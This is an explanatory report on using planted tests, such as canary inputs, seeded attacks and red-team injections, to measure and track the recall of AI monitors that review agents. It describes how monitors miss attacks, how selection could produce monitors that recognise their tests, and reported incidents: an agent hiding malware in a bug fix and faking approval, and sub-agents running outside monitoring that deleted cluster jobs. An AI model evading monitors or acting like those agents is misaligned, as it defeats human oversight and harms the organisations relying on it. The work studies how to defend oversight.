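# Canary inputs and seeded attacks for detecting drift in AI monitors

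## What planted tests of an AI monitor are

An AI monitor is an AI system that reviews the activity of other AI systems and flags misconduct. It may be a language model following a written instruction, a smaller classifier trained for the job, or several of these in a chain. AI companies use monitors to review the work of their own AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks such as writing code or managing computing clusters. In a planted test, a monitor's operators give it a case whose correct verdict they already know, to learn how much the monitor misses and whether it misses more than it did a month ago.

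The monitor's everyday output can't settle either point. When no alarm comes for weeks, the agents may have behaved well or the monitor may have stopped working. Waiting for real violations to reveal which is true takes too long, because serious ones are rare as far as anyone knows. If agents commit two in a year and the monitor catches only half of what it should, it has a one in four chance of missing both.

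The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a long silence of this kind. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors used those platforms. One setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so nothing reached a reviewer. These classifiers screened people's conversations with models, not the work of agents, but an agent monitor could have the same fault. Anthropic later ran a language model over the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. A working classifier would probably have flagged many of the 1,197, but for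 eleven months nobody noticed that the flags were missing.

A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, is about failures during evaluations of the company's models. According to the letter, Anthropic said the earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its past evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

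### From transcript to human reviewer

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works: recall, the share of real violations it flags, and the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags. Both tend to rise if operators lower the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Drift is a change over time in either number, whatever the cause. Selection is any process that keeps, copies or adjusts monitors according to their results. For example, an engineer might try six prompts and keep the best, retrain a classifier on its past mistakes, or switch to a newer model because it scored higher. This is ordinary upkeep, but it matters here because the results often come from planted tests.

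An agent might spend an afternoon repairing a build system and at one point copy a secret access key to a server outside the company. Its transcript contains the user's instruction, the agent's written reasoning, and every command with its output. Sampling software first decides whether a monitor will review the transcript at all. The share reviewed can be small. Anthropic's fuller monitor reviews 0.2% of one broad class of internal traffic, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's disclosures on the security blog ai.rud.is.

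If the transcript is sampled, a first screen checks it, perhaps one step at a time, and passes on anything that looks suspicious. A model reviewer then reads a longer stretch and discards common false alarms, for example if the user had asked for the key to be sent to that server. A human reviewer receives the remaining cases, usually with a summary, and decides whether to escalate them. Anthropic describes a roughly similar pipeline in its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, with people reading about 50 cases a week. This is usually called offline monitoring because the review happens after the agent has acted.

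The transcript with the copied key can drop out at any of these steps. In an invented but plausible example, the first screen flags 90% of such transcripts, the model reviewer keeps 80% of those, and the human correctly escalates 90% of what arrives, so about 65% are escalated. If the sampling software picks up only a quarter of the traffic, the figure falls to 16%. A recall figure therefore means little unless one knows which stage it measures. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticizes Anthropic's published results for this reason, because they give the rate at which monitors flag constructed attacks but not the rate at which those attacks reach a person.

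### Four kinds of planted test

A **known-answer test**, also called a canary input, is a fixed case that operators rerun on a schedule to detect a changed verdict. They could save the transcript with the copied key, record "flag" as the right verdict, and run it through the monitor every night. They should also include a harmless transcript with the verdict "pass", or a monitor that has started flagging everything will look perfect. Anthropic did something close to this when it ran two versions of a monitor on the same material. The newer version flagged 100% of a set of synthetic dangerous transcripts, up from 92% for the older version. On seven internal transcripts that contained reckless behaviour or security risks, the newer version flagged five and the older version flagged six. A difference of one transcript is very weak evidence, but a rising average can easily hide a loss like that.

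A **seeded attack**, which companies call a synthetic attack, is a constructed record of harmful conduct that a working monitor should flag. To make one set, Anthropic prompted a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, to play a misaligned persona, a character working against its developers' aims. Anthropic then collected the model's written reasoning about high-stakes work in coding, infrastructure and alignment research. The monitor flagged 72% of these samples. It sometimes missed reasoning that considered a harmful action and then dropped it, even when the signal was clear enough that Anthropic wanted a flag. A broad enough set of seeded attacks can reveal types of attack that a monitor misses, but only types that the set's makers thought of. GovAI also notes that the resulting detection rates are informative only if the constructed attacks resemble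 real ones.

A **honeypot violation** is a staged breach of a rule, made to look like ordinary traffic, that the monitor should report. In AI safety, "honeypot" more often means a trap that tempts an agent to misbehave, but here the monitor is the one under test. Anthropic tried a small number of scenarios in which a model monitored another instance of itself and a misaligned monitor might have a reason to overlook the other's bad behaviour. It saw nothing concerning, but acknowledges that a model wrote the scenarios, that they were probably not very realistic, and that the grading was largely automatic. This kind of test needs to be realistic because it is meant to expose a monitor that flags obvious exercises but lets the same conduct pass in normal work.

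A **red-team injection** is a new seeded attack that testers design to be hard to catch. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring pipeline. Both versions of the monitor flagged roughly 0% of attacks that used the best human-devised strategy. The newer version's perfect score on the older set of synthetic dangerous transcripts had not revealed this weakness. Anthropic says such strategies would defeat the monitor only if an agent knew about them, and it thinks its current models are unlikely to exploit the weaknesses unaided. That may be right, but it is a claim about what the agents will do rather than whether the monitor can catch these attacks.

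These labels overlap. For example, a red-team injection that operators save and rerun every week becomes a known-answer test and gradually loses any surprise it had.

Any of the four can also reveal a broken alert channel if the operators insert the case where real traffic enters and look for it where people read the alerts. A test that queries the model directly and checks its answer skips the rest of that path. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, planting one blatant request and checking the log would very likely have exposed the fault within a day. But someone would have had to think of testing there, and The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that its previous risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

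### Where drift comes from

Sometimes operators change the monitor itself by replacing its underlying model, rewording its prompt or moving its threshold. For instance, the model behind Anthropic's fuller monitor changed from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 between the Mythos Preview report and the August 2026 report. Known-answer tests suit this case well because the input stays the same. A different verdict therefore points to the monitor, something in its connections, or randomness in the model's output, which a few reruns can check.

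Recall can also fall when the monitor hasn't changed, because the agents change. A newer agent may phrase its reasoning differently or work for much longer at a time. Length alone can affect recall. When Anthropic placed harmless text in front of its internal test cases, the older monitor flagged 81% of them behind 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and 77% behind 400,000, while the newer one flagged 87% at both lengths. A known-answer test written when transcripts were short would keep giving the same result, so operators who relied on it would not see the drift.

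The kinds of misconduct also change. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, according to ai.rud.is, an agent on the live internet registered accounts through the anonymising network Tor and offered an open-source project a real bug fix with a malware installer hidden inside. It then used a second account to fake approval for the change. A test library full of deleted files and copied keys contains nothing like this, so the monitor's score on that library would not change however badly it handled the new attack.

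Finally, the connection or the alerting can break, as on the contractor platforms, or agents can start up in places that were never connected to the monitor. ai.rud.is describes a case of the latter at Anthropic, in which an employee's agent launched sub-agents outside the monitoring and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster. People learned of the problem from the deletion. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

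Engineers who run other machine learning systems know most of these problems. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) review 94 academic and practitioner sources and describe "silent failures", in which a system stays available and returns valid responses while their quality declines. They use "monitoring" more broadly than this report does, to include things like data quality and server load. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation of it and only nine evaluate it in live production.

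### Older versions of the idea

People planted known cases to test checkers long before AI monitors existed. Harlan Mills described a version for software in a 1972 IBM technical report. In this method, as *Software Quality* explains it, one member of a test team inserts a known number of faults into a program and the other members search for faults. The team then uses the share of planted faults found to estimate how many real faults remain.

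Cryptography routinely uses a similar test. FIPS 140, the US government standard for modules that encrypt data, requires a test "using a known answer" for every cryptographic function at power-up, and operators must be able to repeat the tests on demand, according to the requirement text in Mozilla's *VE 09*. HP's manual page *FIPS self-tests* describes how the device runs an algorithm on data whose correct output is already known, compares its output with the correct one, and reboots if they differ. As recently as May 2026, Biggers (2026) submitted a patch that adds such a self-test to the Linux kernel's code for ML-KEM, a newer cryptographic algorithm.

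These self-tests can be very narrow. According to a comment in Android's source code, only one key size per algorithm needs testing. That is tolerable for a cipher because it is exact arithmetic, so a fault in one computation will usually corrupt many others. But a language model's correct verdict on one transcript is only weak evidence that it will judge the next one correctly, even when both describe the same offence.

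(The word "canary" also names secret tokens that give away a data thief, marker strings that show whether a benchmark has leaked into training data, and software releases that go to a few users first; none of these is meant here.)

The antivirus industry's test file is the most instructive of these precedents. Users wanted to check their scanners, but EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares doing so with a real virus to setting fire to the office dustbin to test the smoke detector. In the early 1990s researchers therefore agreed on a harmless 68-character file that scanners would treat as a virus. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the antivirus testing standards body AMTSO, recounts that they kept it simple enough for a helpdesk worker to read out over the telephone. According to AMTSO, detecting the file shows that a scanner is installed and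 "awake", but not that it detects any real virus.

Scanners match the exact string in the EICAR test file, and most report it under an obvious name such as "EICAR-AV-Test". A computer worm once carried the string at the start of its code, and many products reported the worm as the harmless test file. EICAR then tightened the definition to allow only a little blank space after the 68 characters. AMTSO also recalls a commercial program that produced imitation viruses. Some testers used it to compare products, so vendors had to add detection of the harmless imitations to avoid losing marks.

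Those scanners are the plainest example of test recognition, which means responding to a planted test differently from a real violation of the same kind. It requires no awareness or intent from the scanner, and engineers wrote the rule openly. Nobody sets out to write such a rule into an AI monitor, but operators choose prompts, retrain classifiers and replace models according to scores on planted tests. Those tests may differ from real violations in ways the operators never notice, such as a slightly theatrical persona or an unusually tidy transcript. A monitor that relies on these differences would score just as well as one that detects the misconduct. The question is whether selecting on test scores favours monitors that rely on them, so that scores stay high while recall on real violations falls.

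## What planted tests can estimate, and how they show drift

If operators plant 100 seeded attacks and the monitor flags 80, the natural estimate of its recall is 80%. That figure could be wrong by chance, and simple statistics can estimate how large that error is likely to be. It could also be wrong because the seeded attacks differ from real violations. There is a mathematical bound on that error too, but the bound depends on a quantity that is very hard to measure.

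### What a score on planted tests supports

Suppose a monitor flags all of 59 seeded attacks. If its true recall were 95%, the probability of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, and with lower recall it would be smaller. The operators can therefore claim with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, where "95% confidence" means that the method gives a false bound at most one time in twenty. To claim a recall of at least 99% with the same confidence, they need 299 tests without a miss. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor misses none of n tests, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

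Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's recall is at least 95% takes 59 planted tests if the monitor catches them all, and 93 if it misses one. With more misses, operators can compute an exact interval from the binomial distribution. Catching 80 of 100 tests, for example, gives a 95% interval for recall of about 71% to 87%. Small sets give intervals so wide that they are nearly useless. Anthropic's older monitor flagged six of seven internal transcripts and its newer one flagged five, which gives intervals of 42% to almost 100% and 29% to 96%. Even catching all seven would have shown only that recall was at least 65%.

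The same arithmetic works for false alarms. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) gave 1,000 harmless prompts to GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and got no false alarms from either. The exact upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 0.37%. At that rate, a million harmless items a day would produce about 3,700 false alarms.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent draws from one population. Fifty copies of an attack with only the file names changed are closer to one test than to fifty. Estimated recall also depends on the mix of attacks in that population. *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks* (2026) reports separate results for each type of attack on an industrial control network. The detector caught at least 94% of the attacks in each of six types, but only 8% of replayed messages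 and 3% of messages with a manipulated length. Its recall would be 75% on a test set with equal numbers of all eight types, and 98% if the last two were left out.

Nobody knows the right mix of attacks to plant when testing an AI monitor. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) examines a GPT-5.4 monitor that reviews a coding agent. It defines the miss rate of interest as the probability that the monitor fails to flag the transcript containing the agent's first dangerous action. Before deployment, evaluators have no examples of that action to copy, so they must choose an "attack policy", a way of producing dangerous transcripts. The measured miss rate may depend on that choice, and a binomial bound doesn't account for this because it covers only chance variation within one policy.

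### Estimating how many violations nobody found

Harlan Mills's method estimates how many real cases the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 planted violations and 40 real ones, which people confirm. If it catches real violations at the same rate, then 40 is 80% of the total, so there were about 50 and it missed about 10. In general, the estimated total of real cases is N = nS/v, where n is the number of real cases caught, S the number of cases planted, and v the number of planted cases caught. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) calls this the "Labeled Fishes Problem". Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, which correspond to the planted violations, then releasing them and checking what share of them turns up in a later catch.

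Chance alone gives the estimate of 50 a standard error of about four. The method also fails when the monitor flags no real violations, because the formula then returns zero however poor the recall is. Operators can still reason from recall directly. At 80% recall, the monitor would miss a single real violation 20% of the time but would miss both of two violations only 4% of the time, so a month with no flagged violations is fair evidence against two or more.

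*Software Testing Models* gives a second formula, for testers who keep searching until they have found every planted fault. If they planted 19 and found no real fault along the way, their confidence that none exists is 19/20. Operators of a monitor could do something similar by lowering the alarm threshold until it flags all 19 planted cases, then reading everything else it flags. If one real violation exists and looks like the planted ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so the chance that it scores lowest and is missed is one in twenty. The drawback is the number of false alarms that people must read.

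Both formulas work only if planted and real cases are equally easy to find, and experience with software suggests that they often aren't. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people tend to seed faults that are simpler to define and manage. Perhaps for this reason, seeding has successfully estimated how many easy errors remain, but not how many difficult ones. If a monitor's planted cases were easier to find than the real ones, its operators would overestimate its recall and underestimate how many real cases it had missed.

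Capture-recapture, the general method behind the fish example, can work without planted cases if there are two monitors. Suppose monitor A flags 40 real violations, monitor B flags 30, and 24 appear on both lists. With B's catches used in place of the planted set, A has caught 24 of 30, or 80%, so the total is again about 50. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the three counts that the method needs: cases found only by the first inspector (here 16), only by the second (6), and by both (24). Together the monitors found 46 cases, and an estimated 16 × 6 / 24 = 4 were missed by both, for a total of 50.

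This method underestimates the total when both monitors tend to miss the same cases. For example, 100 violations might include 50 easy ones and 50 hard ones, with each monitor independently catching 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each monitor then flags 50, and about 41 appear on both lists, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Operators would conclude that each monitor has a recall of 82% when it is actually 50%. They would also think that about two violations had escaped both monitors, when 41 had.

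Language models seem to share errors. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, had panels of three different models debate factual questions, and unanimous panels were wrong 18% of the time. If the errors were independent, three models with the reported accuracy would be wrong in roughly 7% of unanimous verdicts on yes-or-no claims. The models read each other's arguments, so persuasion may explain some of the excess. Monitors that work separately couldn't persuade each other, but similar training data may still have given them the same blind spots.

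Statisticians can correct for differences in difficulty between cases by estimating the number of hidden cases largely from how many known ones were found only once. In an example from *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), six samples of test reports contain 12 bugs, seven of which appear in only one sample each, and the estimated total is 24. These corrections need more inspectors, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four. No correction can recover a kind of violation that every monitor always misses, because those violations never appear in the counts.

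### A cumulative sum chart for drift

A recall estimate from March may be wrong by June. Operators can check by running a batch of planted tests every month and comparing the results. Suppose recall is normally 95% and operators accept a 5% risk of a false alarm each month. With 100 tests a month, they have at least an 80% chance of detecting a drop within the month only if recall falls to about 88% or lower. With 20 tests, recall has to fall to about 74% or lower, and with 500 tests, to about 92% or lower.

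Waiting until the end of the month also wastes time. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, point out that pooling surgeons' operations over a period can delay the discovery that outcomes have worsened. They recommend a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which updates after every case.

The chart for a monitor is a running score that starts at zero. After each planted test, operators add a number that depends on whether the monitor caught it. To look for a fall in recall from 95% to 80%, they compare how likely the result is at each level of recall. A miss is four times as likely at 80% recall (20% against 5%), so it adds ln 4, or 1.39. A catch is slightly less likely at 80%, so it adds ln(0.80/0.95), or −0.17. If the score drops below zero, they reset it to zero so that a long run of catches can't offset later misses. When the score reaches 5, they raise an alarm. Four misses in a row are enough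 to trigger it, while one isolated miss takes about eight catches to cancel. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for surgical complications. In one thyroid surgeon's record, the chart signalled deterioration at operations 57 and 192.

Once recall has fallen to 80%, the score rises by an average of 0.20 × 1.39 − 0.80 × 0.17, or about 0.14, per test. It takes about 5/0.14 = 36 tests on average to reach the threshold of 5. This estimate leaves out the score's floor at zero and the fact that the last miss usually takes the score past 5. An exact calculation for a chart starting from zero gives about 33 tests.

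The chart will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The usual measure is the average run length to false alarm, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the average number of samples before an alarm when no change occurs. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden showed how to control it: according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a threshold of ln γ keeps the average run at γ samples or more. A threshold of 5 therefore guarantees at least 148 tests between false alarms. That guarantee is very cautious for this chart, as the exact averages show:

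| True recall | Average tests until alarm | Time at ten tests a week |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (no drift) | about 2,600 | 5 years |
| 90% | about 175 | 4 months |
| 80% | about 33 | 3 weeks |

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm threshold, while the delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to it. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7.3 makes false alarms about ten times rarer, but detecting a real fall in recall to 80% then takes about 16 more tests.

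Small drops take many more tests to detect, though. At 90% recall the average step on this chart is slightly negative, so an alarm needs an unlucky run of misses. Retuning the chart for 90% helps only to a limited extent, because each test carries about a seventh as much evidence of a fall to 90% as of a fall to 80%. This evidence is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how much one observation favours one distribution over another on average. It is 0.021 per test for the fall to 90% and 0.14 for the fall to 80%. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), this divergence characterises the trade-off between delay and false alarms. Splitting the tests by type of violation also makes false alarms more frequent. Twenty charts that each receive one test a day would together raise a false alarm about every 130 days, compared with every seven years for one such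 chart.

The scoring treats every test as equally hard. If testers add a batch of difficult red-team injections, the chart may signal drift in a monitor that hasn't changed. Cordier and colleagues adjust for this by giving each patient an expected risk, and operators could similarly give each planted test an expected chance of being missed. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a miss, a miss adds 0.64 to the score if the monitor normally misses 5% of such tests, and 0.29 if it normally misses half.

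When a set of known-answer tests is fixed, a monitor that missed a transcript last night will probably miss it again tonight, so the repeated miss is not new evidence. Operators should compare each test's verdict with its previous one and look at the tests where the verdict changed.

### Testing the whole pipeline

A chart that tracks only the first screening stage would not show drift in a later reviewer model or fatigue in a later human reviewer. If the three stages pass on 95%, 70% and 80% of the violations that reach them, the pipeline's recall is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 0.53.

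Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured on the cases that the previous stage passed on. If testers instead run each stage separately on the full set of planted cases and find the same 95%, 70% and 80%, the pipeline's recall could be anywhere from 45%, if each stage misses different cases, to 70%, if their misses overlap as much as possible. To measure the recall, testers have to put cases in at the start and count those that come out at the end, which takes up reviewers' time. At Anthropic, where people read about 50 cases a week, 59 seeded attacks would take more than a week to read if they all reached the reviewers.

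Leong found a fault that shows why the planted cases must include harmful ones. Reasoning models write hidden working before they answer, and a limit on output length can cut them off before they give a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, they separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. o3 needed 46 tokens to give a valid score for half of the simple harmless prompts, and 117 for half of the harmful prompts with an attack string attached. At a limit of 80 tokens, a harmless known-answer test would nearly always have passed, while o3 gave a valid score for only about one in eight of the harmful prompts. Leong's software treated an empty reply as "unsafe". Software that treated it as "safe" would have let the unscored harmful prompts through without an error message.

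### How far planted and real recall can differ

Every estimate so far assumes that planted and real violations look alike to the monitor. For this, only the input the monitor receives matters. A label in the testers' database makes no difference if the monitor never receives it, but an oddly tidy file name in the transcript might. The monitor may also receive only part of a case. In one of Leong's experiments, the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. This removed the whole harmful passage from 200 of 300 examples, so the classifiers scored only the remaining harmless text.

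If the two kinds of case do differ, there is a limit to how far the two recalls can drift apart. Let p(x) be the probability that a real violation reaches the monitor as transcript x, and q(x) the same probability for a planted one. Let f(x) be the probability that the monitor flags x. Recall on planted tests is the sum of f(x)q(x) over all possible transcripts, and recall on real violations is the sum of f(x)p(x). The gap between them is the sum of

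f(x) × (q(x) − p(x)).

Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest for a monitor that flags every transcript more common among planted cases and no others. The gap then equals the total amount by which q exceeds p, added up over those transcripts. This amount is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Because p and q each sum to 1, the excess of p over q elsewhere is the same size, so the limit also holds in the other direction. Hence

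|recall on planted tests − recall on real violations| ≤ total variation distance.

Suppose that 90% of planted violations are blatant and 10% disguised, while real ones are 60% blatant and 40% disguised. If the cases are otherwise alike, the distance between planted and real violations is 0.30. A monitor that catches every blatant case and no disguised ones scores 90% on the tests and 60% on real violations, which is the largest gap possible at that distance. A monitor that catches 95% of blatant cases and 65% of disguised ones scores 92% on the tests and 83% on real violations.

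The bound holds for any monitor. If operators knew that the distance was at most 0.10, 59 planted tests without a miss would support a claim that real recall is at least 85%. If the distance is 1, some feature always distinguishes planted cases from real ones, and the bound guarantees nothing. Real recall may still be excellent, because the monitor might ignore that feature, but the planted tests alone would not show whether it does.

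The distance is hard to measure. If a transcript is equally likely to be real or planted, the best possible guesser identifies which it is with probability (1 + distance)/2. Testers could train a classifier to make this guess. If it is right 80% of the time on new cases, the distance is at least 0.6. If it does no better than chance, the distance could still be large, because a better classifier might succeed. Such experiments can therefore show that planted transcripts differ too much from real ones, but they can't prove that the two are close enough for the guarantee to hold.

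They also need many real violations to compare with, and operators have few, even if random audits turn up some more. With small samples, a classifier can find differences that don't exist. Leong split a set of harmless prompts at random into two groups and trained a classifier to tell them apart using the 768 numbers with which a safety model represented each prompt. It was right on 94% of the prompts it had trained on and did about as well as chance on the rest. Comparing only the monitor's verdicts would avoid the problem of too many dimensions, but the distance between two sets of verdicts is the gap in recall, so measuring it requires already knowing the recall on real violations, which is what operators are trying to find out.

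Differences between planted and real cases affect a drift chart less than an estimate of recall. If the monitor always catches planted cases at a rate ten points higher than real ones, a broken prompt or a bad model update will probably still lower both rates. The chart fails when the gap grows, for instance because agents find a new way to misbehave and the tests stay the same.

### Detecting drift without planted tests

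Other methods look for changes in ordinary traffic and need no known verdicts. Leong's detector compares the latest 100 scores from a safety classifier with a frozen sample of earlier scores. It raises an alarm when the two distributions differ by more than a set amount. In 87% of simulated runs with a sudden change in traffic, it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on an unchanged control stream. With this 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

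The alarm in these simulations showed that the classifier's scores had changed, not that the classifier had got worse. As Leong points out, the new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless, so even a classifier that flagged every harmful prompt would have set it off. The detector can also miss a real failure, which is worse. Leong tested strings that an attacker had optimised until a small classifier called DeBERTa scored harmful prompts as safe. The detector monitoring DeBERTa's scores missed these prompts in 38 of 40 runs, because successful evasions look like ordinary harmless traffic. The test used only 22 such prompts, but the reason for the failure is general. The false alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a realistic mixture of harmless traffic, until Leong recalibrated the detector on that mixture.

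Leong uses "canary" to mean a second classifier, not a planted input. It scores the same inputs as the first classifier, and operators look for disagreement. Comparing DeBERTa with Llama Guard, a larger safety model from Meta, exposed 37 of the 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe. The best single partner model exposed 46. This method can catch new attacks that nobody thought to plant, but it shares a weakness with capture-recapture, because the models don't disagree when both are wrong. An attacker with full access to two closely related classifiers fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had initially scored as unsafe.

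These methods are also limited when violations are rare. In one simulation, Leong's window detector worked reliably only once harmful prompts made up about 20% of traffic. A cumulative sum chart on the unlabelled scores lowered this to 4%, with a delay of about 930 prompts, but Leong's two checks of its false alarms on mixed traffic contradict each other. If one agent transcript in ten thousand contains a violation, a monitor could start missing every violation without visibly changing the distribution of its scores. Planted tests avoid this problem because operators decide how many violations the monitor receives. A score detector is still useful alongside them because it can reveal a sudden change in traffic, which is a good reason to check whether the planted cases are out of date.

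## How selection can produce monitors that recognise their tests

Selection could keep a monitor's test score high while its recall on real violations falls, even if the agents never changed. Suppose an engineer tries six prompts for a monitor, keeps the one that flags the most seeded attacks, and repeats this every few months with variations on that prompt. The seeded attacks all take place at companies with made-up names, and one prompt makes the monitor more likely to flag activity at companies with unfamiliar names. That prompt will score well whether or not it helps catch real violations.

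For selection to favour test recognition and also lower real recall, four things have to be true:

- Monitors vary in how much they rely on features peculiar to tests.
- The tests carry a cue, meaning something in the monitor's input that is more common in planted violations than in real ones.
- Test results decide which monitors operators keep, and later monitors inherit the winner's habits through a copied prompt or further training.
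- Flagging outside tests has a cost, such as reviewers' time or interrupted work.

If false alarms were no burden, operators could keep a monitor that flags nearly everything. Such a monitor might also recognise tests, but that would do no harm because it would flag the real violations anyway. When false alarms are a heavy burden, operators prefer monitors that flag less, and a monitor that recognises tests can flag less without scoring worse on them.

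### A model of test recognition

A small model, made up for illustration, shows how far the score and real recall could separate. Suppose a monitor recognises a share q of the planted violations and flags all of those. On the other planted violations, and on real ones, its recall is r. Its measured recall is then

M = q + (1 − q)r,

while its real recall is only r. If r falls from 90% to 50% as q rises from zero to 80%, M can stay at 90% throughout:

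| Share of tests recognised (q) | Real recall (r) | Measured recall (M) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 90% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 83% | 90% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 75% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 0.17% |

The last column assumes that operators raise the alarm threshold as recognition spreads, that the monitor's scores for harmless and harmful items follow bell curves of equal width, and that the false alarm rate starts at 5%. Other assumptions would change the figures but not the direction of the trend. Operators who looked only at measured recall and false alarms would think they had cut false alarms by a factor of about thirty without losing recall. A cumulative sum chart of the planted tests would not reveal the problem, and more tests of the same kind would only make the 90% estimate more precise.

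The gap between measured and real recall is q(1 − r), which is 40 points in the last row. This gap is within the total variation bound, because a cue found in 80% of tests and in no real violations makes the distance between their distributions at least 0.8.

The more tests a monitor recognises, the less its score depends on real recall. Each extra point of real recall (r) adds 1 − q points to the score (M), where q is the share of tests recognised. Raising r by ten points therefore raises M by ten points if the monitor recognises no tests, but by only two if it recognises 80% of them. On a set of 100 tests, chance alone typically moves a score of 90% by about three points, enough to hide a two-point gain. Operators could easily reject a monitor that was ten points better at catching real violations, and they would probably not notice if a careless update made it ten points worse.

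By the same reasoning, each point of recognition adds 1 − r points, so operators who start with a good monitor have less to worry about. At 90% recall and no recognition, ten points of recognition add one point to the score, so selection favours real recall ten to one. Further recognition adds more than further recall only when q is larger than r, which happens in the table's example when q reaches about 68%. Recognition can spread earlier if it is easier to acquire than real skill, or if it reduces false alarms.

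The danger that a monitor will learn to recognise its tests is greatest for attacks that monitors hardly ever catch, such as the best ones from METR's tester. If operators trained a monitor on a batch of these attacks, it could go from catching almost none of them to catching nearly all of them by learning to recognise any quirk they shared.

If a share c of real violations also contain the cue, and the monitor flags those too, the gap becomes (q − c)(1 − r). A feature that is equally common in planted and real violations therefore creates no gap, and a monitor should use it as evidence of misconduct.

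### Ofria's digital organisms

In a computer experiment by Charles Ofria, selection produced digital organisms that recognised their tests. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and Ofria was studying how they adapt to high mutation rates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about evolved programs, describes the experiment.

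Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study their robustness to harmful mutations without this effect, so he tried to stop them from getting any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so the test did not register their higher speed.

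Ofria then gave the test environment inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment's. This helped, but replication rates kept improving, because the organisms began to perform the speed-up tasks at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then perform the task in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

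All four conditions held here. Mutation supplied the variation, the fixed inputs were the cue, and the test determined which organisms survived. An organism that also stopped replicating outside the test would have left no descendants.

An important difference from monitors is that Ofria's organisms were under strong selection for speed outside the test, because faster organisms leave more copies without anyone choosing them. A monitor that misses real violations has an advantage only if it also spares its operators false alarms. Ofria's organisms also presumably went through far more rounds of selection than a prompt does, although training a classifier can involve thousands of small adjustments.

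The organisms' second evasion worked by luck and needed no cue. A monitor is unlikely to pass many independent tests by luck. With a recall of 50%, it would flag twenty in a row about once in a million attempts. But luck matters when operators choose the best of many monitors. If they give the same 50 tests to twenty monitors that all have a recall of 80%, and the monitors' errors are independent, the best score will average about 90%. On new tests, the top scorer will average 80% again. Such a drop doesn't by itself show that the monitor had recognised the old tests.

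### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests very well because engineers designed them to. The case is therefore evidence of what test recognition can do, but not of how selection might produce it.

According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, supervisors realised in 2006 that the company could not design a diesel engine that met new US limits on nitrogen oxides and still attracted enough customers. Regulators tested emissions on laboratory rollers using published driving patterns, so employees wrote software that recognised those patterns. The car met the limits during tests, but on the road it cut back its emissions controls and sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. The software's inputs included the steering wheel's position, the vehicle's speed, the engine's running time and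 the barometric pressure, according to the regulator's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

In the larger engines, a urea solution removed nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and the software used less of it on the road than in emissions tests. Using the full amount all the time would have required a bigger tank, which would have taken up trunk space.

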